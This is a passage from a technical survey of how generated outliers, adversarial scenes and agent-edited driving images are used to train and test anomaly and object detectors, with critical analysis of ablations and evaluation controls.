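Here $x_c$ is the piece of street that the patch covered. The likelihood term, $-\log p_\phi(x_c)$, pulls the flow towards normal street content. The divergence term pushes it away by penalising patches that the segmentation model classifies confidently. As in Lee's method, both models minimise the divergence, so the flow cooperates with the segmentation model. The likelihood term makes the patches difficult.

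### Why the divergence has to be mild

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (U+p)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(U,p) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M).$$

Suppose a model has three classes, "road", "car" and "building", and assigns these probabilities to a pixel in a generated patch:

| Road, car, building | KL from uniform | JS from uniform |
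|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.28 |
| 0.99998, 0.00001, 0.00001 | 6.58 | 0.32 |

KL has no upper limit, while JS with three classes never exceeds 0.32. Their effects on training differ even more. Under KL, the gradient on the model's raw score for "road" is 0.65 in the third row and 0.67 in the fourth. Under JS, it is 0.03 and 0.0001, so JS barely changes the model when it is almost certain.

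Using JS protects the model's confidence on real roads when a generated patch happens to look like plain asphalt. However, the model also learns little from a truly strange patch that it confidently mistakes for road, even though such patches would be the most useful for training.

In the paper's ablation, replacing KL with JS while scoring pixels the same way raised AUPRC from 57.5% to 63.0% and lowered FPR95 from 29.0% to 22.8% on the validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track.

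After training, the flow is no longer needed. The segmentation model computes the same divergence for each pixel of a new image, and a nearly uniform prediction marks the pixel as anomalous. This adds 7.8 milliseconds to the 46.5 milliseconds the model already takes for a two-megapixel image.

### Results on real streets

Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, use the same kind of flow to train DenseHybrid, an anomaly detector with two sources of evidence. One part of the network estimates the probability $P(d_{\text{out}}\mid x)$ that a pixel is an outlier. The other estimates how common such a pixel is in normal data, using the raw class scores $s_y$. The anomaly score combines them:

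$$s(x) = \ln P(d_{\text{out}}\mid x) - \ln \hat p(x),\qquad \hat p(x) = \sum_y e^{s_y}.$$

The first part can fail on anomalies that resemble none of the training outliers, and the second tends to make mistakes near the boundary, so combining them should help if their errors differ.

The following results all come from real photographs. Each cell gives AUPRC and then FPR95, in percent.

| Test | Plain classifier confidence | NFlowJS | DenseHybrid, generated patches | DenseHybrid, real outliers |
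|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 28.0 / 72.1 | 56.9 / 34.7 | 51.5 / 33.2 | 78.0 / 9.8 |
| Obstacle track | 15.7 / 16.6 | 85.5 / 0.4 | 64.0 / 0.6 | 87.1 / 0.2 |
| Lost & Found, unknown classes only | 30.1 / 33.2 | 89.3 / 0.7 | 78.8 / 1.1 | 78.7 / 2.1 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 1.8 / 44.9 | 39.4 / 9.0 | 51.8 / 11.5 | 43.9 / 6.2 |

The first column comes from a different network, so the improvement over it is not due only to the patches. StreetHazards allows a closer comparison, because NFlowJS and a plain confidence score had equal accuracy on the known classes. With NFlowJS, AUPRC rose from 7.5% to 22.2% and FPR95 fell from 27.9% to 16.2%, but these images are simulated, and NFlowJS also scores pixels differently.

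The two DenseHybrid columns give the better comparison, because they differ mainly in where the outliers came from. Grcić and Šegvić describe the version with generated patches as only slightly worse, which is fair for small obstacles on the Lost & Found images but not for the anomaly track. The objects there are large, and the version with generated patches has an AUPRC 26.5 points lower and a false-positive rate more than three times as high. A likely reason is that the patches contain no objects, only what look like abstract textures with hints of road, sky and buildings. Grcić and Šegvić concede that a flow trained on traffic scenes could hardly be expected to generate a sofa. General-purpose inpainting models can generate one, even without guidance from the detector.

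Part of the 26.5-point gap may be an artefact, because the real outliers used in training can overlap with the anomalies in a benchmark. The detector has then, in effect, trained on some of the anomalies it is tested on. Both papers warn about this overlap, but neither measures it in these tests, so it is hard to say how much of the gap it explains.

DenseHybrid is more complex than NFlowJS but doesn't clearly perform better when the patches are generated. NFlowJS has the higher AUPRC on the first three tests, where both methods used the same segmentation network and the same three training datasets. For Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the table's results come from different networks. When Grcić and colleagues applied NFlowJS to the type of network that DenseHybrid used there, it scored 43.7% AUPRC and 8.6% FPR95, so each method did better on one of the two measures.

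The case for generated patches is stronger where suitable real outliers are scarce. Grcić and colleagues trained on aerial photographs of Brasília and held back boats and harbours as the unknown classes. Training with objects cut from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, gave an AUPRC of 38.4% and an FPR95 of 12.5%. Training with the flow's patches and the same loss gave 44.1% and 8.8%. Grcić and colleagues attribute the difference to the camera angle, since ADE20K contains few objects seen from above.

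*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) compared signals that the flow could receive from the detector, using StreetHazards and a small, fast network. The JS divergence gave an AUPRC of 16.6% and an FPR95 of 21.8%, while the losses from DenseHybrid's two parts gave 16.7% and 19.3%. These losses also train the flow to generate patches that the detector flags, so training is still cooperative. Real outliers gave 23.8% and 18.8%, so the choice of signal affected AUPRC much less than the choice between generated and real outliers.

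### A generator that tries to pass as normal

*Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection* (Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) gives the generator the opposite goal. Its system, DA3D, begins with an autoencoder, which compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs the input from it. An additional training step makes the codes of normal data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A second network, the alarm network, takes the decoder's internal activations as input and outputs an anomaly score from 0 to 1.

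The generator turns random noise $n$ into new codes by minimising

$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_n\big[A(G(n)) + C(G(n))\big].$$

$A$ is the anomaly score, so the generator is rewarded when the alarm network scores its anomaly as normal. With this term alone, the easiest solution would be to copy normal data. The critic $C$ prevents that by giving high values to the codes of normal data and to the generator's current output, and low values to random codes from a Gaussian twice as wide. To lower $C$, the generator has to produce codes outside both the normal region and the regions it already covers, but not too far out.

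| | Lee's GAN and NFlowJS | DA3D |
|---|---|---|
| The generator gains when the detector | is unsure, which is the right response | accepts the anomaly as normal |
| What keeps the outliers close to normal data | The discriminator or the likelihood term | The detector's own mistakes |
| Shortcut if nothing prevents it | Obvious anomalies, such as noise | Copies of normal data |
| What prevents the shortcut | The discriminator or the likelihood term | The critic |

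The sign also affects what the detector can learn. A cooperative generator tends to produce examples that the detector already handles correctly, which teach it little. An adversarial generator produces examples that the detector currently fails to flag, and has to produce different ones once the detector learns to flag those. But some of these examples may really be normal, and training on them would teach the detector to flag normal data. DA3D's generated codes overlapped with the normal ones at some points in training.

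Schulze and colleagues tested DA3D on ten datasets, including card transactions, network traffic and small images of digits and clothes, but no scenes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. DA3D averaged 0.81, compared with 0.79 for random codes drawn from the wider Gaussian without a trained generator, and 0.70 for plain noise in the input. So most of the improvement came from placing the outliers in the space of codes, and the adversary added little. Its largest gain was on handwritten digits, from 0.56 to 0.67, but the six runs on that dataset varied by about as much. When 1% of the training data were unmarked anomalies, the trained generator and the random codes tied at 0.74.

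Neither Schulze and colleagues nor the Zagreb group tried both signs on the same detector, so it is unclear which works better. FenceGAN, an earlier system that also generates samples at the boundary, averaged only 0.61 on the ten datasets. Schulze and colleagues point out that such methods, including Lee's, need examples of real anomalies to find suitable settings.

### When joint training collapses

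Joint training can end in mode collapse or in trivial outliers. A GAN is prone to mode collapse because its discriminator scores how realistic each image looks, which doesn't require the images to differ. If one blurry texture gives the generator a low loss from both the discriminator and the classifier, further training does little to make its images more varied.

Lee and colleagues tested a remedy called the pull-away term. For a batch of $M$ generated images it is

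$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{G(z_i)^\top G(z_j)}{\|G(z_i)\|\,\|G(z_j)\|}\right)^2,$$

the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of images. Minimising it makes the images less alike. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of LSUN scenes rejected rose from 39.1% to 49.1%, but the share of house numbers rejected fell from 25.4% to 13.2%. More variety evidently does not help against every kind of anomaly, and Lee and colleagues left the term as an option.

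*Enhancing Anomaly Detection via Generating Diversified and Hard-to-distinguish Synthetic Anomalies* (2024) builds diversity into the generator by training several networks to alter normal examples. One constraint keeps their changes orthogonal, so that the networks don't all learn the same change, and another keeps the altered examples close to the normal ones, so that they aren't too easy to detect. DA3D's critic has a related effect because it penalises the generator for staying where it is, though Schulze and colleagues present it as a way to avoid copying normal data.

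A flow resists collapse because of its likelihood term. If it assigns low probability to one kind of content, such as sky, the loss rises for every crop of sky. Making such crops 100 times less probable adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the loss for each one. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images, Grcić and colleagues found that the flow's patches gave an AUPRC of 94.9% on the obstacle track and 61.4% on the anomaly track, compared with 80.8% and 56.1% for a GAN's patches. Covering the normal data still doesn't guarantee that the outliers surround it, let alone that they resemble the anomalies a car will meet.

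Pretraining the models also helps. When Grcić and colleagues trained both models together from random weights, AUPRC on the anomaly track was 56.9%. Pretraining the segmentation model raised it to 61.4%, and pretraining the flow as well raised it to 63.3%. An untrained classifier's predictions are uncertain for every input, so the generator can't initially use that uncertainty to locate the boundary.

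### Diffusion models as the generator

Bogdoll and colleagues describe Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which avoids badly drawn outliers by generating features instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in the network's internal features and samples unlikely points from it. The network trains on these points directly. In Grcić and colleagues' comparison, features generated this way did about as well as the GAN's patches and worse than the flow's.

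Dream-OOD (2023) turns such features into pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It first trains an image encoder to place the features of a photograph near the text model's code for its class name, such as "cat". It then samples features from sparsely populated areas at the edge of a class and puts them into the prompt in place of the class name. Stable Diffusion then generates an image from the altered prompt, often of an odd object that resembles the class without belonging to it. The classifier trains on these pictures as outliers. Unlike a flow trained only on street scenes, Stable Diffusion can draw recognisable objects.

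*BOOD* (2025) uses the classifier more directly to choose the features. It takes the training features closest to a decision boundary, pushes them across it, and decodes them into images with a diffusion model. This is close to a pixel-level attack, but on features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the paper reports an average FPR95 of 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for the previous best method.

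The reduction is large, but pushing features out of a known class is a questionable step, because the decision boundary has another known class on its other side. A feature pushed too far from "cat" may end up in "dog", and the decoded picture is then an ordinary dog labelled "outlier". The useful features are in the narrow zone between the classes, where the decoded object is neither a cat nor a dog.

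*GOOD* (2025) steers the sampling process rather than the text codes, using a classifier trained on the normal data. At the image level, it follows the gradient of the classifier's log-partition function, $\ln\sum_y e^{s_y}$, towards lower values. DenseHybrid uses the same quantity to estimate how common a pixel is in normal data. At the feature level, GOOD pushes the sample away from its nearest neighbours among the normal images. Both signals guide sampling towards images that the classifier scores as unfamiliar, so this generator also cooperates with the classifier, and the pretrained diffusion model keeps the result looking like a picture. The generator needs no further training, so it cannot collapse during joint training, but the guidance can still favour a narrow range of outliers.

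Tests of these diffusion methods mostly use images with a single main object, and the classifier only has to accept or reject each whole image. A street scene is harder because most of it is normal, so a score for the whole image would mainly reflect the road and buildings around an anomaly. Using Dream-OOD, BOOD or GOOD on street scenes would require placing the generated object in a scene at a plausible size and with plausible lighting, and training the detector to find its outline.

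## How can a detector's failures steer the generation of whole scenes?

Since a generated object has to fit the scene around it, some adversaries control the scene as well. Seshia and colleagues suggested doing this with a differentiable renderer, which draws the scene and passes the detector's gradients back to the scene's settings. Later systems search through trees of vehicles and traffic rules, or have a language-model agent edit the scene. They also differ in how the detector's errors reach the generator.

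### Gradients through a renderer

*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, including Seshia and Jha, 2019) puts the suggestion into practice. Its system converts a street image into a description that includes the shape, position and colour of the cars. The attack changes the description, and a generative network redraws the image. The system can adjust the cars' colour, position, rotation and 3D shape, as well as the weather and the surrounding foliage.

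Let $\theta_k$ be one of these settings, such as the angle of a car, and let $x_i$ be the colour values of the image. The chain rule gives the effect of that setting on the detector's loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

The first factor is the gradient that PGD uses to attack pixels. The second, which comes from the renderer, is how much each colour value changes as the car turns. Their product, summed over the image, shows which way to turn the car to raise the loss. The attack moves every setting a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this for only six steps because more made the images unintelligible. Three people chose the step sizes by eye, since large steps twisted cars into shapes that no longer resembled vehicles.

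Jain and colleagues targeted SqueezeDet, a small detector for driving, using images from Virtual KITTI, a collection of simulated road scenes. They first retrained the detector on images that had gone through the whole process unedited, so that rendering flaws alone would not make it fail. Shetty and colleagues did not take this precaution in their comparison.

Changing a single setting had almost no effect. On small sets of 50 images, mAP stayed between 98.2% and 99.7%, compared with 99.4% without an attack. Changing position, rotation and shape together lowered it to 65.9%. On a larger set of 882 images, the same combination lowered mAP from 85.95% to 57.78%, but recall only fell from 93.6% to 93.2%. The detector still found nearly as many objects, so most of the drop in mAP must have come from false boxes and badly ranked confidence scores. In one example, it detected pedestrians where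 there were none.

Retraining the detector on 4,792 ordinary images and 1,547 images altered by the semantic attack raised its mAP on attacked images to 72.76%. Retraining with the same proportion of pixel-level examples gave 56.7%, no better than before. On unaltered images, the detector retrained on the semantic attack scored 84.73%, slightly below its original 86.17%. Every test image was a redrawn virtual scene, so the experiment shows resistance to this attack but doesn't test whether detection improves on real photographs.

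### Scenes built under traffic rules

The gradient method needs access to the detector's gradients and can only adjust cars already in the image. *Semantically Adversarial Driving Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Integration* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) avoids both restrictions by describing a scene as a tree. The root covers the whole area. A region with several objects splits into four smaller regions, each of which is empty, contains one object or splits again. An autoencoder turns each tree into a code $z$ and back. A small change in $z$ can add or remove a vehicle, because the decoder determines at every node whether the region splits further.

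The tree also gives traffic rules something to attach to. A rule can concern one node, such as the width of a road, or a node and its children, such as a lane and the direction of the vehicles on it. After each step of the attack, the system decodes the scene, corrects anything that breaks a rule, and looks for a nearby code that produces the corrected scene $\hat x'$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{u}\Big(D\big(\mathrm{decode}(u),\,\hat x'\big) + \tfrac12\|u - z\|^2\Big).$$

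$D$ measures how far the decoded scene is from the corrected one, and the second term keeps the new code close to the one the attack had found. The rules thus serve as the constraint set $C$ in the general objective. They can also help the search. In a toy task of reproducing a known arrangement of boxes and plates from a random start, the average error was 135.1 without rules and 14.5 with them. But those rules described the target arrangement, and an attacker has no such description of an unknown failure.

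The driving test targeted four models that label every point in a LiDAR (laser) scan. Ding and colleagues treated them as black boxes and used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the loss for untried codes from the results so far and uses those estimates to choose the next code. The search gets only a single number per scene, which doesn't show which vehicle caused the error, but it works on any model that someone can run. A simulator generates the scan from the tree, so the correct labels are known.

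Within 100 trials, this search clearly reduced the models' accuracy, while an attack that shifted individual laser points had almost no effect. A simpler search over vehicle positions sometimes reduced accuracy more, but it placed vehicles on top of one another. The rule-guided scenes also transferred better between models. On scenes made against the other three models, PointNet++'s overlap with the true vehicle points (intersection over union, or IoU) was 0.51 to 0.61, compared with about 0.95 for the point attack. The newer Cylinder3D's IoU stayed at 0.89 to 0.92.

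Part of this transfer may come from crowding. One of the rules keeps vehicles close together so that the scene contains more of them, and crowded scenes are probably harder for any model. The transfer table has no row for random scenes that obey the same rules, so it doesn't show how much the search added. The driving experiments test only the attack, not whether training on the scenes would help.

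### An agent that edits driving scenes

Both methods need someone to design a scene description in advance, and neither produces photorealistic images. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses large pretrained models to describe scenes and to generate images. A language-model agent edits real driving scenes, and it receives the detector's errors as example images, class names and written advice. The detector, StreamPETR, predicts three-dimensional boxes from six camera images. It is trained on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested on the 150 scenes of the validation split.

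In each round, the system first scores the detector on the validation split and picks the 75 scenes with the lowest average precision. For each of these, it lists up to four weak classes, the ones where the detector falls furthest below its own average for the class. It then looks for training scenes with a similar road layout and similar motion of the camera car, giving layout 70% of the weight. It keeps 16 clips per difficult scene, so a round has about 1,200 editing jobs.

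The agent, a GPT-6 model, receives six views of the difficult scene, the list of weak classes and the first frame of a training clip. It can change the weather, insert objects or submit the scene. To insert a motorcycle, for example, a vision-language model proposes a spot on the road, a geometric program computes a suitable 3D box there, and an image-editing model draws the motorcycle. The drawing may miss the planned position or size, so another vision-language model locates the motorcycle in the image and the program refits the 3D box to it. This system therefore also adjusts the label to match the image, whereas most generators in this field are designed to make the image match a label fixed in advance.

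If a check rejects the insertion, the agent receives the reason and can try again. In the first round, it did so after 431 of 520 failed insertions, usually by placing the same kind of object on a different side. A video generator turns each submitted frame into a six-camera clip with labels. The detector then trains on the real data and all the synthetic clips so far, and the next round starts from the detector's new weaknesses.

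Between rounds, a language model also updates two sets of notes. One records which edits tend to succeed in which conditions, and the other records which kinds of edit coincided with better detection. One tip in the second set was to try inserting every weak class still missing from a scene before submitting it. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, but only the detector and the notes improve, while the agent's weights stay the same.

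| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real scenes only | 0 | 39.82% |
| Plus the whole training set regenerated | 0.94 | 41.89% |
| Plus targeted scenes, one round | 0.17 | 44.17% |
| Plus targeted scenes, three rounds | 0.48 | 45.98% |

Three rounds of targeted editing beat regeneration of the training set by 4.09 points, with about half as many synthetic frames. The first round accounts for more than half of that lead. Targeted editing improved detection of bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, the three classes with the fewest labelled boxes in the training set. Regeneration made detection of bicycles worse and barely improved detection of the other two.

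The notes had a smaller effect. Without them, the detector still gained 0.93 points between the first and third rounds, compared with 1.81 with them. In the third round, the notes raised the success rate of insertions from 66.1% to 86.9%, but the agent made fewer attempts with them, so it added about one object per scene in both cases. If the notes improved the training data, they must therefore have done so by changing which edits the agent chose.

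### What the comparison leaves open

Yao and colleagues choose their targets from the same validation split they use to report results. They never edit validation scenes, so the detector does not train on copies of the test images. But half of those scenes serve as targets in each round, the agent sees pictures of them, and the notes record which edits raised the validation score. The synthetic data are therefore fitted to these 150 scenes, and the reported gain is probably larger than the gain on new streets. Choosing targets from one half of the split and reporting results on the other would help measure the difference.

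It is also unclear how much the detector's errors contributed. The regenerated training set contains the same labelled objects as the original, whereas the agent adds new ones. A detector can improve on motorcycles just because it has seen more of them, and counting labels is enough to find the rarest classes without running a detector.

Yao and colleagues ran a control with random targets that could have settled this, but they compare only the resulting edits, not the mAP of a detector trained on them. With random scenes and no list of weak classes, the agent inserted objects in 34.4% of jobs, compared with 96.9% under targeting, and the clips with insertions had 6.8 new boxes on average instead of 9.3. These figures show that the agent follows its instructions. Even a comparison of mAP would mix the effect of choosing better targets with the effect of adding more objects. A fairer control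 would ask the agent to insert as many objects as the targeted agent did, from the rarest classes, into random scenes.

The scores also have no error bars. A 4-point lead is too large to dismiss as chance, but the 0.88-point difference between the versions with and without notes could well be due to chance.

Generated scenes can also have wrong labels. In a test where the agent had to plan all its edits at once, the system accepted 117 of 1,248 insertion attempts, about 9%, although the target region had not changed. Each of these could leave a box around an object that isn't there, much as JTGD's generator could produce bare asphalt that gets labeled as a pothole. One finished clip had a box for a pedestrian who never appeared. Yao and colleagues argue from this that the agent should see the result of each edit, which seems right, but they don't report the same count for the interactive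 version. Even if the region has changed, the label could be wrong because the editor might have drawn the wrong thing.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested failure feedback with better controls, though for models that plan a car's path. They took reconstructed street scenes and inserted pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. They used a development set to decide which levels of difficulty needed more training data, and computed the final scores on scenes that played no part in any decision. All versions of the planner had the same number of training steps. The planner avoided a collision in 75.1% of cases when the mix of new data was based on its latest failures, 72.3% when the mix was based on its failures after the first round and then kept fixed, and about 69% when the mix was uniform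 or random.

This is decent evidence that failure feedback can help, and that it helps more when it is kept up to date. However, the test scenes were made in the same way as the training scenes, so these percentages don't measure performance on real roads. The collision-free rate can also mislead on its own. Each training scene was paired with a matching scene without the pedestrian, and when these matching scenes were left out, the rate rose to 94.4%. It rose only because the planner moved less, even on clear roads, where its progress fell from 0.669 to 0.224.

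### Keeping the hard regions and redrawing the rest

Most methods so far create or alter the object that is difficult for the detector, which can make the label wrong where it matters most. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the difficult parts of a real photograph and generates new surroundings for them. Because the difficult pixels are real, their labels are as reliable as the original annotation, and the model has to recognise, for example, the same bus in a different street.

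The method trains segmentation models and measures difficulty by entropy. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$ at some pixel, the entropy there is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. The system averages the entropy over all pixels of each class, then selects classes from most to least uncertain until they cover at least 10% of the image. If buses have the highest average entropy and fill 6% of the image, and walls have the next highest and fill 5%, the system keeps both and redraws the other 89%.

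An ordinary inpainting model, SDXL, draws the new surroundings from a general prompt about street photographs. It slightly alters the pixels it should preserve, so the system copies the originals back. The training loss ignores every generated pixel, so if the inpainting model draws a strange car, the car provides context for the segmentation model but no training label. After training, the system measures the entropy again and repeats the process with the regions where it is now highest.

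Röhrich and colleagues report mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU averaged over classes, on real validation images. With 10% of the Cityscapes street photographs for training, mIoU rose from 69.60% to 71.67% after one round and 72.24% after three. On BDD100K, also with 10% of the data, it rose from 59.60% to 61.17%, and on UAVID, a set of aerial photographs, from 60.31% to 63.99%. The scores with synthetic data are averages over five runs.

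They also changed the rule for choosing which regions to keep and left the rest of the method the same. DriveDreamer-RSI lacks this kind of control.

| Part of the real image kept | mIoU on Cityscapes, one round |
|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 69.60% |
| Classes the model is most confident about | 70.06% |
| A random square | 70.53% |
| Random classes | 70.61% |
| Most uncertain classes, original surroundings | 70.13% |
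| Most uncertain classes, new surroundings | 71.67% |

Choosing uncertain classes instead of random ones added about 1.1 points, roughly as much as random choice had added over real data alone. The spread between runs was 0.2 to 0.45 points, so the difference is probably real. Extra training on the same uncertain regions in their original setting gave only 70.13%, so the new surroundings mattered too.

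The advantage depends somewhat on the 10% threshold, which did best of the five values tried on the same validation images. The method scored 71.00% with a 5% threshold, 71.29% with 15%, and 70.54% with 25%. The last score was no better than that of random classes with a 10% threshold. The advantage also varied by class. After one round, IoU for buses had risen from 56.8% to 68.0%, but IoU for trains had barely changed, at 57.1%, while keeping a random square gave 62.8% for trains. By the third round, the method's IoU for trains had risen to 65.3%.

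Protecting the labels clearly raised the score. When the system neither restored the original pixels nor ignored the generated ones, the score was 69.10%, below the result for real data alone. Either measure alone brought it to nearly 71%.

With the full Cityscapes training set, one round gave 76.85%, compared with 76.78% for an untargeted method that redraws every object. Three rounds gave 77.69%, but the untargeted method was run for only one. Targeting may therefore matter most when labelled images are scarce. The method can put a bus from the photographs in a new street, but it can't produce an object that no photograph contains, such as a fallen bicycle.

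A segmentation loss can skip individual pixels, but an object detector proposes boxes all over the image. Applying the same idea to a detector would therefore require its loss to ignore every box in the generated area. Otherwise, a well-drawn car there would count as a false alarm.

### Is the agent still an adversary?

An adversary, as defined earlier, is rewarded when the detector fails on the image it has just made. Jain and colleagues' attack and Ding and colleagues' search both fit that description. Similar generators now attack driving planners. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one of them, AdvScene, to place one extra vehicle where a given planner is likely to crash. The failures AdvScene finds do not carry over to planners it was not trained against.

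The agent in DriveDreamer-RSI starts from the detector's failures on real images, but nothing in the loop checks whether the detector also fails on the edited ones. The agent's notes favour edits that coincided with a better validation score, which guides it towards improving the detector. The generation is therefore targeted but not adversarial. Röhrich and colleagues' method isn't adversarial either, since the model's uncertainty is only used to decide what to keep and doesn't influence what SDXL generates.

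Rewarding the agent for improving the detector instead of making it fail discourages the usual shortcuts, because training on black or mislabelled images is unlikely to raise the validation score. This approach also fits the results of Blaas and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, where the strongest attack did not make the best training data.

But this feedback is slow and imprecise. A gradient gives the effect of each setting on each image, while the agent gets feedback only after a complete training run, which combines the effects of more than a thousand edited scenes. The language model's notes therefore rely on guesses about which edits helped, based on only three rounds of results.

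The notes can also steer the agent away from difficult cases. In one example, the agent without notes added a second bus that partly hid the first, then repeatedly failed to insert more. With notes, it stopped after one bus. This avoided some failed attempts, but it also left out the partly hidden bus, which is the kind of hard positive that A-Fast-RCNN's occlusion network was built to imitate.

The agent could easily become a real adversary if it saw the detector's output on each edited frame and earned a reward for every missed object. But it might then earn rewards for failed edits, such as the 117 empty insertions. A detector can't find a pedestrian who was never drawn, so these edits would be the agent's most reliable source of reward unless the checks caught every one.

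## How much of the gain comes from targeting the detector?

A detector can improve on generated images for reasons unrelated to its errors. It trains on more images, often for longer, and often on more examples of rare classes. To separate these effects from the effect of targeting, one needs three scores on the same real test images: $S_R$ after training on real images alone, $S_U$ with untargeted generated images added, and $S_T$ with targeted ones. The total gain is then

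$$S_T - S_R = (S_U - S_R) + (S_T - S_U).$$

Here $S_U - S_R$ is what generated images add without feedback from the detector, and $S_T - S_U$ is what targeting adds on top.

A fair test of targeting compares targeted and untargeted images from the same generator, with the same number of images in each set. Ideally, the two sets also have the same number of objects from each class, since otherwise a gain from adding rare-class objects could be mistaken for a gain from targeting. The detector trained only on real images needs as many updates as the others. Each detector also needs several training runs, because changing the random seed can move its score by a point or more. The test images must not be used to choose targets or settings.

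Few systems meet all these conditions. Yao and colleagues did not report mAP for random targets in DriveDreamer-RSI, and Shetty and colleagues compared their semantic adversary with AutoAugment but not with random appearances.

### Six small datasets

Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) come closer in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*. They took 200 labelled real images from each of six detection datasets, which include MRI scans, cotton plants and road traffic, and added 50, 100 or 200 generated images. To generate these, they used an inpainting model to redraw a chosen object in a real image, keeping its box and label. They then trained YOLOv7 on each set with the same three seeds.

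They compared four rules for choosing which objects to redraw. One chose at random and another set a quota for each class. A third used dataset statistics to favour combinations of class, size, shape and position that the real images seldom contain. The last rule multiplied this statistical score by the detector's weakness on the class:

$$P_t = B_t\,W_c,\qquad W_c = 0.5\,(1-AP_c) + 0.5\,C_c.$$

$B_t$ is the statistical score of object group $t$. $AP_c$ is the average precision for class $c$ of a detector trained only on real images, and $C_c$ is how often that detector confuses the class with others. A class with an average precision of 0.2 and a confusion rate of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.7, while one with 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.15.

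| Rule for choosing objects | Mean change in validation mAP, in points | Comparisons with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.91 | 11 of 18 |
| Dataset statistics | +2.37 | 12 of 18 |
| Class quotas | +1.02 | 11 of 18 |
| Dataset statistics and detector feedback | +0.98 | 9 of 18 |

Each comparison covers one dataset and one number of added images, averaged over the seeds. Random choice beat detector feedback by 1.93 points. The statistics rule gives a cleaner comparison because the feedback rule differs from it only by the factor $W_c$, which lowered the mean by 1.39 points.

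These averages are unreliable, though. MRI scans supplied about 95% of the statistics rule's total gain, and without them its mean gain drops from 2.37 points to 0.15. Félix and colleagues break down the results by dataset only for this rule, so the MRI results may also have determined how the other rules ranked. On another dataset, Robotmaster, the change in mAP had a standard deviation of 34 to 37 points between seeds, which makes its average nearly meaningless. The results are weak evidence that feedback does harm, but they are evidence against a large benefit from this form of feedback.

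The feedback was also simple, with one weight per class that the researchers computed before generating any images and never updated. The generator therefore had no information about which individual objects the detector missed. The tests provide little evidence about an adversary that keeps adapting, which did better than a frozen one in A-Fast-RCNN.

Only the statistics rule was tested on held-out images, because it had produced gains most often. With the number of added images chosen on validation data, mAP rose by 3.02 points on average. It rose by 10.18 points on MRI scans, 5.28 on Underwater, 3.06 on Robotmaster and 2.83 on Cotton, but fell by 2.79 on Road Traffic and 0.43 on Aquarium. Part of the average gain may come from longer training. Every detector made 100 passes through its data, so one with 200 added images received about twice as many updates as one trained only on real images.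 This does not affect the comparison between the four rules, since they added the same numbers of images.

Measures of image quality poorly predicted which generated images would help. Across datasets and doses, the correlation between quality score and change in mAP was between −0.41 and 0.32 for all seven measures, and 0.12 for the commonly used Fréchet inception distance. Filtering out faulty edits raised mAP in only 7 of 18 comparisons.

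### Rare classes are not always the difficult ones

Detector feedback is needed only if it works better than choosing classes by counting their labels. In *One Image is All You Need*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026) chose classes mainly by rarity, and their results show where this falls short. Their system, WMGen-v1, uses language models to describe a reference photograph and vary the description, and a diffusion model to draw a new scene. On ROADWork, a set of photographs of road construction zones, they added images for four classes with fewer than 100 real training images each.

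One of those classes was bike lanes, with 61 images. The YOLO detector already had an average precision of 46.8% on bike lanes, above its mean of 43.3%. Its average precision on work equipment, with 464 images, was only 4.7%, yet that class received no new images. Using the detector's results to choose classes would probably have reversed these priorities.

New images of a rare class can also hurt similar classes. On LaRS, a set of photographs taken on water, Zeng and colleagues added 60 images of floats and animals, and average precision for swimmers fell from 35.9% to 20.7%. They link the drop to confusion among small objects on the water surface. Overall mAP still rose from 46.9% to 50.2%, but only because average precision for floats rose from 0% to 38.4%. The mean over the other ten classes fell slightly. Only three validation images contain a float.

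In Félix and colleagues' experiments, the choice of generator sometimes mattered more than the choice of targets. With equal numbers of images and no feedback, Faster R-CNN scored 37.3% on ROADWork with images from a GAN, 39.8% with a diffusion model and ordinary prompts, and 42.5% with WMGen-v1. The YOLO detector's scores with the three generators were within one point of each other.

### Feedback in image classification

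Image classifiers are quicker to retrain than detectors, and two studies used them to test feedback more directly. *GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks the real training images by the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class and selects those with the lowest. A language model slightly changes their captions, Stable Diffusion generates new images from the changed captions, and the classifier trains on these images. The next round selects images using the updated classifier. A filter uses the variation in the classifier's gradients during training to discard generated images that seem not to belong to their class.

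Their ablation adds these parts one at a time.

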